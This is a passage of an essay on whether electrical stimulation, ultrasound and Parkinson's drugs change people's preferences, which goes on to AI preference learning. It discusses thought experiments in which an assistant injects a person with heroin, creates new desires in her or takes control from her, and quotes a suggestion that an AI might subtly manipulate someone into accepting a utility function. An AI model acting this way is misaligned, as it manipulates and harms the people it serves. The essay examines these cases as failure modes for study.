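The 2020 experiments are stronger evidence for values in the brain than recordings alone, because Ballesta and colleagues predicted which juice the current would favour. But the same prediction follows without a common scale of value, if the cells signalled only the amount of each juice and adjusted to the range of amounts on offer. In the worked example, the current would then add a tenth of four drops, or 0.4, to every offer of grape juice, and a tenth of six drops, or 0.6, to every offer of tea. The monkey would treat one drop of grape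 juice as 1.4 drops, which under the three-to-one rule is worth 4.2 drops of tea. It would treat 3.6 drops of tea as 4.2, so the exchange rate would shift by the same amount as it would if the cells signalled value. On this account, the current changes how much juice the monkey expects, which is a belief.

The experiments on thirst and satiety count against this account, because the cells' responses changed as the monkey tired of a juice, even though the amounts on offer stayed the same. But the cells that Pastor-Bernier and colleagues describe signalled the value of the chosen option, whereas Ballesta and colleagues attribute the shift in the exchange rate to cells that signal the value of each offer. A stronger test would be to stimulate a monkey's brain before and after it had drunk its fill of one juice. If the cells signal value, the current's effect should depend on how much the monkey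 still wants each juice, even when the amounts on offer are the same.

Hayden and Rubén Moreno-Bote had proposed a related theory, that animals consider options one at a time and accept or reject each. Ballesta and colleagues argue that, if so, a weak current in the 2022 experiment should have made choices noisier when applied during the first offer as well as the second. But they had chosen the amounts offered to discourage the monkeys from deciding before the second offer. The monkeys may have compared values because this task rewarded comparison, and an animal that finds one piece of fruit at a time might choose differently.

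### Ultrasound in people

*The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* reports that activity in people's ventromedial prefrontal cortex, near the middle of the front of the brain, rises with the amount they are willing to pay for food. Testing whether such signals cause people's choices is much harder, because researchers cannot put electrodes into healthy volunteers. But focused ultrasound can change brain activity through the skull without surgery.

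Yaakub, Eraifej and colleagues (2025), in *Non-invasive ultrasonic neuromodulation of the human nucleus accumbens impacts reward sensitivity*, aimed ultrasound at the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain that helps people learn from rewards. Dopamine carries signals to this region, and Parkinson's drugs that imitate dopamine occasionally cause compulsive gambling. Twenty-six healthy adults attended three sessions at least a week apart. In one, they received 80 seconds of ultrasound aimed at the left nucleus accumbens. In another, the researchers aimed it at the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region nearer the surface, to check that any effect depended on the target. In the remaining session, participants heard a recording of the ultrasound's sound but received no ultrasound.

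After each treatment, the volunteers lay in a brain scanner and played a learning game with three symbols. One symbol gave a reward 70 per cent of the time and the others 30 per cent. On each trial, the volunteer chose between two of the symbols and saw either a tick or a cross. After every 25 trials, a different symbol became the best, so the volunteers had to learn again. The ticks counted towards a bonus of up to £10.

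After ultrasound to the nucleus accumbens, people were more likely to repeat a choice that had just earned a tick. The effect was about half a standard deviation compared with the session without ultrasound, and somewhat larger compared with the one that targeted the other region. By the end of each run of 25 trials, they also chose the best symbol more often, although Yaakub and colleagues examined this only in the parts of the session where the first effect had been clearest. In the scans, the nucleus accumbens responded more strongly to expected rewards.

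The change was not always useful. A symbol that gives a tick only 30 per cent of the time will still sometimes give one. After the ultrasound, people tended to pick that symbol again on the next trial, even when the best one was available.

### Why faster learning is not a new preference

Yaakub and colleagues explained these choices with a model in which people keep an estimate V of how likely each symbol is to give a reward. After choosing a symbol, they move its estimate towards the result:

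new V = V + α × (r − V),

where r is 1 for a tick and 0 for a cross, and α is the learning rate. The model fitted best with separate learning rates for ticks and crosses. Ultrasound to the nucleus accumbens raised the rate for ticks but not for crosses.

Suppose someone estimates a symbol's chance of paying off at 0.5 and then gets a tick. Her new estimate is 0.7 if her learning rate is 0.4, and 0.8 if it is 0.6. The higher rate makes her more likely to choose the symbol again, but only because she believes it will pay off more often, not because she wants the bonus more.

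The ultrasound might also have made each reward more attractive, but the model could not have detected this because it gives every tick a value of 1. If a tick were worth 1.25 to her and her learning rate had stayed at 0.4, her new estimate would be 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75, which is again 0.8. One tick is therefore not enough to distinguish a faster learner from someone who cares more about winning. Over many trials their estimates would diverge, since those of the person who cared more could rise above 1.

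A better way to tell them apart would be to offer choices that need no learning. If the ultrasound increased people's desire for money, they should be willing to do more boring work, or give up more of a favourite snack, for the same amount of money. Yaakub and colleagues did not offer such choices, so their results do not show that anyone's preference for money, or for any other good, changed.

They also tested three patients who already had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens as a treatment for severe anorexia. With the electrodes on, the patients were less likely to repeat a rewarded choice and chose the best symbol less often than with them off, which is the opposite of what happened after ultrasound. The electrodes delivered 130 pulses a second. Researchers often assume that such rapid stimulation suppresses activity, and they think this kind of ultrasound increases it. The patients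 were also unusually responsive to rewards with the electrodes off. Either difference could explain the opposite result, and the experiment had too few patients to tell which does, but it supports the idea that the nucleus accumbens affects how people respond to rewards.

### Brief changes with little aim

The monkeys' choices fit the simple utility function well, both with and without the current, at least between two juices. Specificity is much harder to achieve. The 50-microamp current raised the value of both juices, and the experimenters could favour one only by changing the amounts on offer. Letting a monkey drink its fill of grape juice lowers that juice's value more selectively than any of these currents. The ultrasound was specific in another sense, since it affected learning from rewards but not from their absence, and stimulating the other region did not have this effect. But it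 would presumably make people repeat rewarded choices more often whether the reward was money, food or praise.

There is little evidence about whether the effects of stimulation extend to other behavior. The monkeys' faster responses suggest that the 50-microamp current affected more than which juice they picked, but nobody tested whether they would have worked harder or waited longer for a drink. Such a test would be difficult because the current lasted only a second.

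In the monkey experiments, trials with and without the current came in random order, and the experimenters compared the two kinds. This design relies on the effect of the current disappearing almost at once, because a change that lasted into the following trials would have affected both kinds and been harder to detect. So these experiments give no reason to think that the monkeys kept their new exchange rate once the current stopped.

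The effects of ultrasound lasted longer. The volunteers played four rounds of the game, starting on average about 15, 28, 35 and 48 minutes after the treatment. Their tendency to repeat rewarded choices was higher in all four rounds than in the session without ultrasound, but the difference was statistically clear only in the second and third. Yaakub and colleagues did not follow the effect beyond that day, and they spaced the sessions a week apart on the assumption that it would be gone by the next one.

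## Parkinson's drugs that cause compulsive gambling

The ultrasound volunteers had one 80-second treatment, but people with Parkinson's disease may spend years taking daily drugs that act on the dopamine system. The disease gradually destroys dopamine-producing cells in the midbrain, causing tremor, stiffness and slow movement. Doctors can prescribe levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, or a dopamine agonist such as pramipexole or ropinirole, which imitates dopamine at its receptors. Both help patients move, but some patients, mostly those on agonists, also begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex so compulsively that it seriously harms them.

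This change comes from outside the patient and affects decisions about her own savings and family, whereas most of the experiments so far involved small prizes. It isn't strictly an edit, because an edit is deliberate and doctors don't prescribe pramipexole to make patients gamble, but the same four tests apply.

### How many patients change

Doctors call these behaviours impulse control disorders. *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium* (Witt, Levin and colleagues, 2024), a guideline from the German Society of Neurology, describes four main ones: gambling despite repeated losses, buying far beyond one's income or needs, excessive preoccupation with sex, and binge eating. Individual patients have also taken to stealing, reckless driving or getting tattoos.

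In the largest survey that Witt and colleagues cite, 14 per cent of more than 3,000 patients had an impulse control disorder, and a third of those had more than one. A Spanish comparison, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, found such disorders in 12.7 per cent of patients and 1.6 per cent of people without Parkinson's. Figures are higher in surveys that include more behaviours. In *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, about 45 per cent of European patients reported at least one behaviour from a list that included excessive hobbies and overuse of Parkinson's medication. Only 4.2 per cent reported compulsive gambling, compared with 23.2 per cent for binge eating.

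Corvol, Artaud and colleagues (2018), in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, followed French patients for up to five years. Among the 306 who had no impulse control disorder at the start, an estimated 46 per cent developed one within five years. This figure covers all 306, although Witt and colleagues attribute it to patients taking agonists. Corvol and colleagues give 51.5 per cent for patients who had ever taken an agonist and 12.4 per cent for those who never had. About 87 per cent of the whole cohort had taken one, so the overall figure should be close to 46. It is higher than the survey figures partly because it includes patients whose disorder later went away. The share of the cohort with a disorder at a given time rose from 19.7 to 32.8 per cent.

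The French patients did not receive their drugs at random, so the gap between 51.5 and 12.4 per cent could partly reflect differences between the patients, such as age, since younger patients are at higher risk. But the disorders were more common with higher doses and longer treatment, and they gradually resolved after patients stopped taking agonists. This is strong evidence that the drugs are largely responsible.

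### Several ways to make someone gamble

Suppose Anna can take a bet with an even chance of winning €10 or losing €6. Winnings arrive at once, but she has a month to pay her losses. A simple model of her choice has five quantities that a drug might change. She values a gain of x euros at g × x, where g is her sensitivity to gains, and a loss of x euros at −λ × x, where λ is the weight she puts on losses. If the money changes hands t months later, she divides its value by 1 + k × t, so a higher k means that she cares less about the future. A general pull towards gambling, b, adds the same amount to every bet. The advantage of this bet over refusing it is

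d = ½ × g × 10 − ½ × λ × 6/(1 + k) + b,

and she takes it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/s)), where s is the amount of noise. If g is 1, λ is 2, k and b are 0, and s is 1, then d is −1 and she takes 27 per cent of such bets.

The table shows five changes that would each raise this to 73 per cent. Four alter a quantity in the model, and the fifth gives Anna a false belief about her chances. The choices in the last three columns could help tell the changes apart. The job in the final column is unpleasant enough that she would normally accept it half the time.

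| Change | Takes the bet | Takes it if losses are due at once | Prefers an even chance of €10 to a certain €5 | Does the job for €10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity to gains rises from 1 to 1.4 | 73% | 73% | 50% | 98% |
| Weight on losses falls from 2 to 1.33 | 73% | 73% | 50% | 50% |
| Discounting of delay rises from 0 to 0.5 | 73% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| Pull towards gambling rises from 0 to 2 | 73% | 73% | 88% | 50% |
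| Believes she wins 59% of the time | 73% | 73% | 71% | 50% |

Noise alone could not produce such a rise, since it can only bring her closer to 50 per cent.

A change in g or λ alters how much Anna wants money or minds losing it, so it changes her utility function in the ordinary sense. A change in k also alters her preferences, but only between money now and money later. The pull towards gambling is harder to classify because a utility function over sums of money doesn't include it. An economist could say that Anna now enjoys gambling for its own sake and count that enjoyment as part of the outcome. A psychologist might call the pull a reflex unrelated to her preferences.

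### Levodopa in healthy people

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2015), in *Dopaminergic Modulation of Decision Making and Subjective Well-Being*, gave levodopa to healthy people and offered them three kinds of choice. In some trials they chose between a certain gain and a gamble on a larger gain or nothing. In others they chose between a certain loss and a gamble on a larger loss or nothing. In the rest they chose between not betting and a gamble that could win or lose money. Every gamble had a 50 per cent chance of success. Levodopa made people gamble more in the trials that involved only gains, but not in the other two kinds.

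In the model above, greater sensitivity to gains or a lower weight on losses should have made people accept more of the gambles that mixed gains and losses. Neither change fits the results well. A pull towards gambling that operates only when people have something to win and nothing to lose fits better. Rutledge and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. Their data fitted a model in which levodopa strengthened people's tendency to approach possible rewards, which they call Pavlovian approach, better than a prospect theory model in which it changed people's attitudes to risk. However, *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency* describes a different model of the dopamine system that reproduces the same pattern, so Pavlovian approach isn't the only possible explanation.

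Rigoli, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine Increases a Value-Independent Gambling Propensity*, tested for the pull more directly. They asked 32 healthy people to choose between a guaranteed sum, from £1 to £6, and an even chance of double that sum or nothing. The two options were worth the same on average, as in the table's third column of choices. Levodopa had no clear effect on the group as a whole, but the lighter half, for whom the fixed dose was effectively stronger, gambled more after levodopa than after a placebo. The increase did not depend on the size of the stakes, which fits a general pull towards gambling.

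This is also some evidence against a simple change in belief. If people thought they would win 59 per cent of the time, the gamble's advantage would be 18p when the certain sum was £1 and £1.08 when it was £6, so the drug's effect should have grown with the stakes. Rigoli and colleagues still consider greater optimism a possible explanation. Their title also makes a stronger claim than their results support. When they fitted a model with a separate term for the general pull towards gambling, levodopa did not significantly change that term, even after they accounted for body weight.

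Other experiments have not found this effect. Symmonds, Wright and colleagues (2013), in *Assaying the Effect of Levodopa on the Evaluation of Risk*, found no systematic change in attitudes to risk in two studies of 20 people each. *Baseline impulsivity may moderate L-DOPA effects on value-based decision-making* tested 87 people and found that levodopa made the more impulsive ones less inclined to take risks for gains. One dose of levodopa may therefore have a small effect that differs from person to person, and it is a poor model of taking an agonist for years. Corvol and colleagues found no strong link between levodopa and impulse control disorders in their patients.

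### Patients who gamble no more than others

In *Subjective feelings associated with expectations and rewards during risky decision-making*, Liebenow, Jiang and colleagues (2024) studied 18 Parkinson's patients with impulse control disorders and 12 without. Each patient came in once on medication and once after at least eight hours without it. They chose between a guaranteed $1 to $6 and a 50-50 gamble between two other amounts, neither below zero, and on about a third of trials they rated how they felt about the result.

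Patients with a disorder gambled no more than the others, and the drugs made no difference. Average gambling rates in the four conditions were all between 45 and 48 per cent. In every condition, patients were more likely to gamble when the gamble was worth more on average and less likely when the certain sum was larger. The drugs could still affect gambling in ways this study would have missed. Liebenow and colleagues classified patients by a score that also covered shopping, eating and sex, so some of those with a disorder may never have had a problem with gambling. Nobody could lose money in the task or put off paying a debt, so it could not have detected whether patients gave less weight to losses or later debts.

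The groups did differ in what affected their feelings. Liebenow and colleagues estimated how much people's ratings depended on the average value of a gamble they had taken and on how much better or worse than average it turned out. Off medication, the weight on average value was 0.11 for patients with a disorder and 0.23 for those without. On medication, the weights were 0.17 and 0.19, too close to distinguish. The drugs may have made the feelings of patients with a disorder depend more on a gamble's average value, but the change within that group was not statistically clear.

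Tests of effort and patience have shown clearer differences. Dawson, Ortelli and colleagues (2023), in *Motivational and myopic mechanisms underlying dopamine medication-induced impulsive-compulsive behaviors in Parkinson's disease*, let patients on medication choose between an easy task and a harder one that could earn more. In 55 trials, patients with compulsive behaviours chose the harder task 11.4 times on average, and other patients chose it 6.8 times. Patients with compulsive behaviours also discounted delayed rewards more steeply. In the model, these results point to a higher g and a higher k. But Dawson and colleagues compared different people, all on medication, so some of the differences may have existed before treatment.

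### Pramipexole and impatient mice

Animal experiments can compare the same individuals before and after a drug. Zhuang, Lemak and colleagues (2025), in *Aberrant striatal firing mediates impulsive decision-making in a mouse model*, used a toxin to destroy some of the dopamine cells in mice, which gave them mild symptoms of Parkinson's. The mice then chose between a small reward at once and a larger one after 0, 3, 6 or 9 seconds. Zhuang and colleagues described their choices with the formula

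percentage of choices for the larger reward = 100 × A/(1 + K × delay),

where A reflects sensitivity to the size of the reward and K reflects impatience.

Here too, different changes can look the same in a single test. Suppose a mouse has an A of 0.9 and a K of 0.1, so it chooses the larger reward 47 per cent of the time when the delay is nine seconds. Either lowering A to 0.7 or raising K to 0.16 would reduce this to 37 per cent. With no delay, however, the mouse with the lower A would choose the larger reward 70 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the more impatient mouse with the higher K.

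Pramipexole made 31 parkinsonian mice, on average, less sensitive to the size of the reward and more impatient, while the same dose did not significantly change the choices of 16 healthy mice. The effect grew over four treatments. When Zhuang and colleagues tested the parkinsonian mice after 48 hours without the drug, their sensitivity to size had recovered, but they were still more impatient. Other parkinsonian mice, which were given no pramipexole, also became more impatient when the researchers excited or inhibited particular cells in the dorsomedial striatum. This is good evidence that the drug's effects on such cells can cause the change in behaviour.

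The lower A is difficult to interpret, since noise would also make a mouse choose the larger reward less reliably. It is also the opposite of the human results, in which patients with compulsive behaviours chose the harder task more often as the reward grew. Greater impatience appears in both species and would help explain compulsive gambling and shopping, because the pleasure is immediate and the debts come later. However, the mice waited only a few seconds for a reward, so the finding may not apply to delays as long as the wait for a credit card bill.

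### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish "wanting" a reward from liking it. Liking is the pleasure of getting the reward, while "wanting" is an urge to pursue it that need not match any goal the person would give if asked. On their theory, dopamine is mainly responsible for this urge, so a patient on a dopamine agonist could feel a much stronger urge to play a slot machine without enjoying it any more than before.

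A drug that increased only "wanting" would change a patient's utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense if she started choosing the slot machine over things she used to prefer. Her utility in Bentham's sense, which is pleasure, would stay the same.

The evidence from drugs partly supports the distinction. Dawson and colleagues' patients with compulsive behaviours worked harder for rewards, and Liebenow and colleagues cite earlier work in which patients with impulse control disorders reported more "wanting" when on medication. In *Dopamine Agonist Increases Risk Taking but Blunts Reward-Related Brain Activity*, Riba, Krämer and colleagues (2008) found that healthy people chose riskier lotteries after taking pramipexole, although parts of their brains' reward system responded less to unexpectedly large wins. But a brain response does not measure pleasure, and levodopa does seem to affect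 enjoyment. According to the Rutledge Lab's *How does dopamine affect decisions and happiness?*, people felt happier after small wins when they had taken levodopa than when they had taken a placebo.

Dopamine may also change how much people think they will enjoy something. *Dopamine Enhances Expectation of Pleasure in Humans* tested this by asking people to rate future events before and after imagining them on levodopa. A patient who gambles because she overestimates the pleasure of winning has a false belief that repeated disappointment ought to correct. If the drug has instead increased her "wanting", disappointment might not stop her.

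### When the drug is reduced

Doctors usually respond to these disorders by gradually reducing the agonist or stopping it. Witt and colleagues cite one study in which 80 per cent of patients recovered after a lower dose and everyone recovered after stopping. In the French cohort, however, as many as half of the patients still had symptoms a year after stopping, and 30 per cent still had them after two years. *Efficacy and safety of clonidine for the treatment of impulse control disorder* (Laurencin, Timestit and colleagues, 2023) cites a retrospective study in which only 40 per cent of patients were in remission 3.5 years after reducing or stopping their agonist.

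The 40 per cent figure is not evidence that agonists permanently change most people's motivation, because it includes patients who were still taking a lower dose. Many patients who stop agonists also need other dopamine drugs to move, and one of these, levodopa, can cause the same disorders, though less often. About a third of patients develop a withdrawal syndrome, which can include anxiety, irritability and apathy, and this prevents some from stopping at all. Others may continue the compulsive behaviour from habit after the drug's direct effect has gone.

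A recovery does not always show that the drug was responsible, because symptoms can improve without any change in medication. Laurencin and colleagues tested clonidine, a drug that acts on a different chemical system, in 39 patients whose Parkinson's drugs stayed the same. Seven of the 20 patients on a placebo improved enough within eight weeks to count as successes. Witt and colleagues found no randomised trials of reducing or stopping agonists, so nobody knows exactly how much of the improvement comes from the change in dose.

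### What patients think of their own behaviour

The standard definition of these disorders describes a failure to resist an impulse, which suggests that the person is struggling against something she does not want to do. Some patients fit this description, but others feel satisfaction rather than distress when they gamble or shop. Witt and colleagues therefore advise doctors to also ask someone else about the patient's behaviour. According to Laurencin and colleagues, patients sometimes do not recognise that they have a disorder and often underestimate how serious it is, from lack of insight, denial or shame.

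Two patients could make the same losing bets while one wishes she did not want to gamble and the other is content. A utility function fitted only to their bets would be the same for both, although the first has a desire about her own desires that the second lacks. Their choices might differ if someone offered to bar them from the casino when they were calm and at home. The first might accept and even pay for it, while the second would refuse. But refusal would not prove that the second patient's new taste for gambling was her own, because the drug could have changed her opinion of gambling as well as her urge to do it.

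### Broad effects that can outlast the drug

In the laboratory, a simple utility function with some noise fits patients' choices between gambles, and the function is much the same on and off medication. But patients made the choices that changed their lives outside the laboratory, and researchers have seldom measured their preferences before the first prescription. Testing the same people on choices involving gambles, delays and effort before they start an agonist and again months later would show whether their utility function had changed.

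The drugs do not target a particular motivation. A doctor who wanted a patient to gamble more could not rely on pramipexole, because it might make the patient binge on food instead or have no effect on the patient's motivation. In the large survey, a third of the patients with an impulse control disorder had more than one.

The same breadth makes transfer more plausible with these drugs than with a random price or a swapped photograph. The drugs can cause compulsive shopping, eating and gambling, and patients with compulsive behaviours also work harder in laboratory tasks unrelated to their compulsion. But the change does not appear in every setting. In Liebenow and colleagues' experiment, patients with these disorders gambled no more than others for small prizes.

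In some patients, the compulsive gambling lasts for years after the dose is reduced, far longer than any known effect of the currents or ultrasound. It is less certain that the new preference also lasts, because habit could keep someone returning to the same slot machine after the extra desire to gamble has gone. Researchers could test this by checking whether former agonist users are unusually drawn to kinds of gambling they never tried while taking the drug.

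## A machine that learns a person's preferences while changing them

When a Parkinson's patient starts gambling, her relatives remember that she never used to, and her doctor knows that her drug can cause it. A machine that inferred her wishes only from her behaviour would have no reason to treat the gambling differently from anything else she did, unless its designers had given it one. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrated this problem with a thought experiment called the *Heroin model*, in which an artificial assistant tries to do what a person wants and ends up injecting her with heroin.

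### The heroin model

The assistant can either force heroin on the person or leave her alone. If it leaves her alone, she mildly avoids heroin, and if it injects her, she desperately seeks more.

The assistant doesn't know her utility function, so it considers 25 candidates. In the five simple ones, her attitude to heroin is the same whether or not the assistant injects her. The utilities of being injected and being left alone are 2 and −2 if she loves heroin, 1 and −1 if she likes it, 0 and 0 if she is indifferent, −1 and 1 if she dislikes it, and −2 and 2 if she hates it. In the other twenty, which are mixed, her attitude depends on whether the assistant has injected her. For example, if she loves heroin when injected and dislikes it otherwise, the injection has a utility of 2 and being left alone has a utility of 1.

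The designers have told the assistant that heroin is probably bad, so it starts with a 45 per cent probability that she dislikes heroin and a 45 per cent probability that she hates it. Even if she loved heroin in all the remaining cases, the expected utility of injecting her would be only

0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15.

Leaving her alone would have an expected utility of 1.15, so the assistant leaves her alone.

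Then it learns how people react to heroin. It interprets their reactions using its designers' rule that people are rational, so someone who loves heroin seeks it strongly, someone who dislikes it avoids it mildly, and so on. Under this rule, all five simple functions are wrong, because each predicts the same reaction with or without an injection. Only one of the 25 functions, the mixed one described above, predicts desperate seeking after an injection and mild avoidance without one. Since 2 is more than 1, the assistant injects her.

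This calculation does not include any change in her preferences. The assistant treats "loves heroin if injected" as something that was always true of her, although the injection creates the desire. The mixed function works like the one that values coffee highly until the first of March and hardly at all afterwards. A single function fits her behaviour with and without the drug, so by the test of fit, nothing has been edited. The model is too small for the other three tests, because it contains only one preference and one occasion for acting on it.

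Learning more about people made the assistant more dangerous. It would have been safe if its rule had been that anyone who has been injected seeks heroin, whatever her utilities are. Her craving would then be no evidence of her utilities, and the assistant would have to rely on her mild avoidance of heroin when left alone. Five utility functions fit that avoidance. The simplest, that she dislikes heroin whether or not she is injected, started with a probability of 45 per cent, and the other four had at most 10 per cent between them. The simplest would therefore have a probability of at least 82 per cent, and injecting her would have an expected utility of no more than about −0.45, compared with 1 for leaving her alone. But no observation could have led the assistant to adopt this rule, because her behaviour is compatible with both this rule and the one it used.

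### How much a craving counts for

The comparison of 2 with 1 is the weakest step. In the discussion below *Heroin model*, a commenter pointed out that subtracting 1,000 from the utility of everything that follows an injection would leave the predicted behaviour unchanged. The person would still seek heroin once injected, but the injection would have a utility of −998, so the assistant would not inject her. Adding a constant to a whole utility function is harmless, but this constant applies only to what follows an injection. Her behaviour can't reveal it because the assistant chooses whether the injection happens.

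Armstrong agreed that the utilities need a common scale. He had been thinking of an assistant that treats the strength of a craving as a sign of how rewarding heroin is. The commenter asked why the craving wouldn't instead show how bad it is to go without it, and Armstrong agreed this was a good point. Another reader imagined a drug whose only effect is to cure its own terrible withdrawal symptoms. A sensible person would refuse the first dose but badly want the second, so her later craving wouldn't be a reason to have given her the first.

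The commenter proposed watching whether the person tries to bring about the injection or prevent it. Someone who locks her door against the assistant is choosing between the two outcomes, which puts the utilities of both on one scale. This would probably stop the first injection, but it helps less afterwards because she might then leave the door open.

The model therefore shows that an assistant could make this mistake under a particular rule and scale, not that every assistant that learns from behaviour would. In a milder version, a system could show someone manipulative advertisements and conclude from her purchases that she really likes the products.

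### Different wants behind the same behaviour

The rule that people are rational caused most of the harm, so it would be useful if a machine could learn the right rule by watching people. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that it can't. They treat the behaviour an observer sees as the result of a hidden reward function and a hidden planner. The reward function here means the utility a person attaches to each action in each situation. The planner is the method by which she turns those utilities into actions, well or badly.

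The person in the heroin model avoids heroin when left alone and seeks it once injected. The table gives four combinations of utilities and planner that each produce exactly this behaviour.

| Interpretation | Utility of avoiding and seeking heroin when left alone | Utility of avoiding and seeking heroin when injected | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants nothing | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | Avoids heroin when left alone and seeks it when injected, whatever the utilities |
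| She is perfectly rational | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | Takes the action with the higher utility |
| She is perfectly perverse | −1 and 0 | 0 and −1 | Takes the action with the lower utility |
| The drug overrides her | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | Takes the action with the higher utility when left alone, and seeks heroin when injected |

Most people would accept something like the last interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann showed how to construct the other three for any behaviour. They also showed that reversing the sign of every utility, and reversing the planner to match, always produces another pair that fits the behaviour. Reversing the last row this way gives a person who has always wanted heroin and perversely avoided it until the injection.

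A person's behaviour does not rule out any utility function. For any utility function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces what the person actually does. More data can't help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

Suppose an assistant must bring Anna coffee or tea. One has a utility of 1 for her and the other −1, but the assistant has no information about which is which. If it tosses a coin, her expected utility is 0, which is 1 less than if it had brought the drink she prefers. A policy that favours one drink has a larger expected loss if she prefers the other. The largest possible loss is 2, so even the most cautious policy has an expected loss of half that. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem that extends this result to longer sequences of actions. For any policy, some utility function makes the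 loss at least half the largest possible.

### Why the simplest explanation is no better

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces Anna's behaviour is a million characters long. A planner and a set of utilities that fit her behaviour can't together be much shorter, because applying the planner to the utilities reproduces the behaviour. But the interpretation that she wants nothing needs only that program plus a line setting every utility to zero. The interpretation that she is rational needs only the program plus a line that gives a utility of 1 to whatever she does. These absurd interpretations are about as simple as any explanation can be. Counting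 the program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

A sensible interpretation is probably longer, since it has to include which of Anna's choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. For example, it would have to specify how much an arbitrary number raises the price she will pay for chocolates, and why it raises the price she will pay for wine by less. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, as they do over the Allais gambles, so a list of her mistakes would contain information about whoever wrote it. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible interpretation is longer. They also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which that interpretation took a single character.

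The conjecture matters less than it might seem, because even if the sensible interpretation were the simplest, reversing its signs would give an almost equally simple one with the opposite implications for what the assistant should do.

People can judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they could not have learned from behaviour alone, about what is worth wanting and what counts as a blunder. An assistant would need similar assumptions. The ones now in use, such as that people are roughly rational but make random errors, work well on many ordinary problems. They are most dangerous when the assistant can change the person, because it can then mistake the effects of its own influence for her wishes.

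Evidence from inside a person's head could help show what they want. In one example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and infer from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and infer from his confident play that he has the better hand. She would reason differently in each case but make the same call. To use that difference in reasoning, an observer would have to know which activity in her brain represents her chance of winning. Researchers face a similar difficulty with value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex.

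Having nearly the right assumption may not be enough either. Suppose an assistant is 99 per cent sure that desires it creates don't count. If it leaves a person alone, she will have a utility of 50. It could instead give her a new desire that is very easy to satisfy. This would reduce her utility to 49.6 by her original preferences, but if the new desire did count, her utility would be 100. The expected utility of creating the desire is

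0.99 × 49.6 + 0.01 × 100 = 50.1,

so the assistant creates it. An assistant that knew her utilities perfectly might also take control away from her, because she makes mistakes in pursuing what she wants and it would make fewer.

### Constructing a utility function from partial preferences

In 2019 Armstrong proposed a way to supply some of the missing assumptions. According to the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the AI in his proposal would do most of the work of inferring a person's preferences, while people would decide what counts as a preference and how to combine preferences.

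Armstrong starts with "partial preferences", in which a person imagines two situations that differ in one respect and prefers one of them. She might wish she were rich instead of poor, or not want to walk down an alley in case someone mugs her. These comparisons are part of how she thinks, so they can provide information that her behaviour alone does not. Armstrong acknowledges that calling them her preferences is still an assumption.

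The assistant would find partial preferences by asking her short hypothetical questions or predicting her answers, since long conversations could create new preferences. It would then group similar preferences, extend them to situations she had never considered, put them on a common scale and add them up. Her preferences about her own preferences would adjust the weights in that sum. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic reply, describes the procedure as working from the top down, with each level changing how the assistant combines the preferences below it.

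Suppose Anna's craving for a cigarette has a weight of 3 in favour of smoking, while her concern for her health and her dislike of the smell each have a weight of 1 against. The total is 1, so the function favours smoking. But she also wishes that cravings influenced her less. If this wish halves the craving's weight, the total falls to −0.5 and the function favours not smoking. If it reduces the weight by only a quarter, the total is 0.25 and the function still favours smoking.

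It is hard to see what fact about Anna would settle which reduction is correct. Armstrong accepts this because he wants to construct an adequate utility function, not discover one that already exists. He hopes that different ways of constructing it would all avoid disasters, since a strong preference, such as not wanting everyone to die, would have heavy weight in any of them. He estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that this approach could lead to safe AI.

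One reader doubted that machine learning could extend partial preferences to every situation. Extending a preference for happy conscious beings, for example, would require knowing which physical systems are conscious, an unsolved philosophical problem. Another observed that once the designers have chosen a method, the assistant cannot check the result against any independent record of what the person really wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more broadly that utility functions neglect values that may have no common measure, and that preferences leave out much of what values mean to the people who hold them. If so, Armstrong's weighted sum would leave out the same things.

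People also tend to reject values that someone else tells them they have. Armstrong suggested involving the person in constructing her own utility function. But he also wrote that, if the function seemed safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate her into accepting it. A commenter replied that people who found out would trust the AI less. The manipulation would also edit her preferences, even though the procedure was designed to find out what she wanted before anyone influenced her.

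### Language models that estimate what someone would pay

Developers already use a much quicker method, in which they give a language model a written description of what someone likes, ask it for numerical judgements, and fit a utility function to the answers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one utility function could reproduce those answers. The test concerns how well the models describe a person's preferences, not whether the models have preferences of their own.

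Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $500 for flight A, which costs $400, and up to $620 for flight B, which costs $450. Flight A would leave her $100 better off, and flight B $170. The model should then also estimate that the price of flight B would have to rise by $70 to make the two offers equally good. If it gives any other figure, no single set of dollar values fits all its estimates.

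Ford and colleagues asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They wrote three descriptions of a customer for each kind of product, which gave nine sets of questions. Each model answered every question 15 times, so that averaging would remove most of the random variation. In all nine sets, five of the models gave answers that no single utility function could fit. The sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, clearly did so in only four, perhaps because its answers varied more, which made inconsistencies harder to detect.

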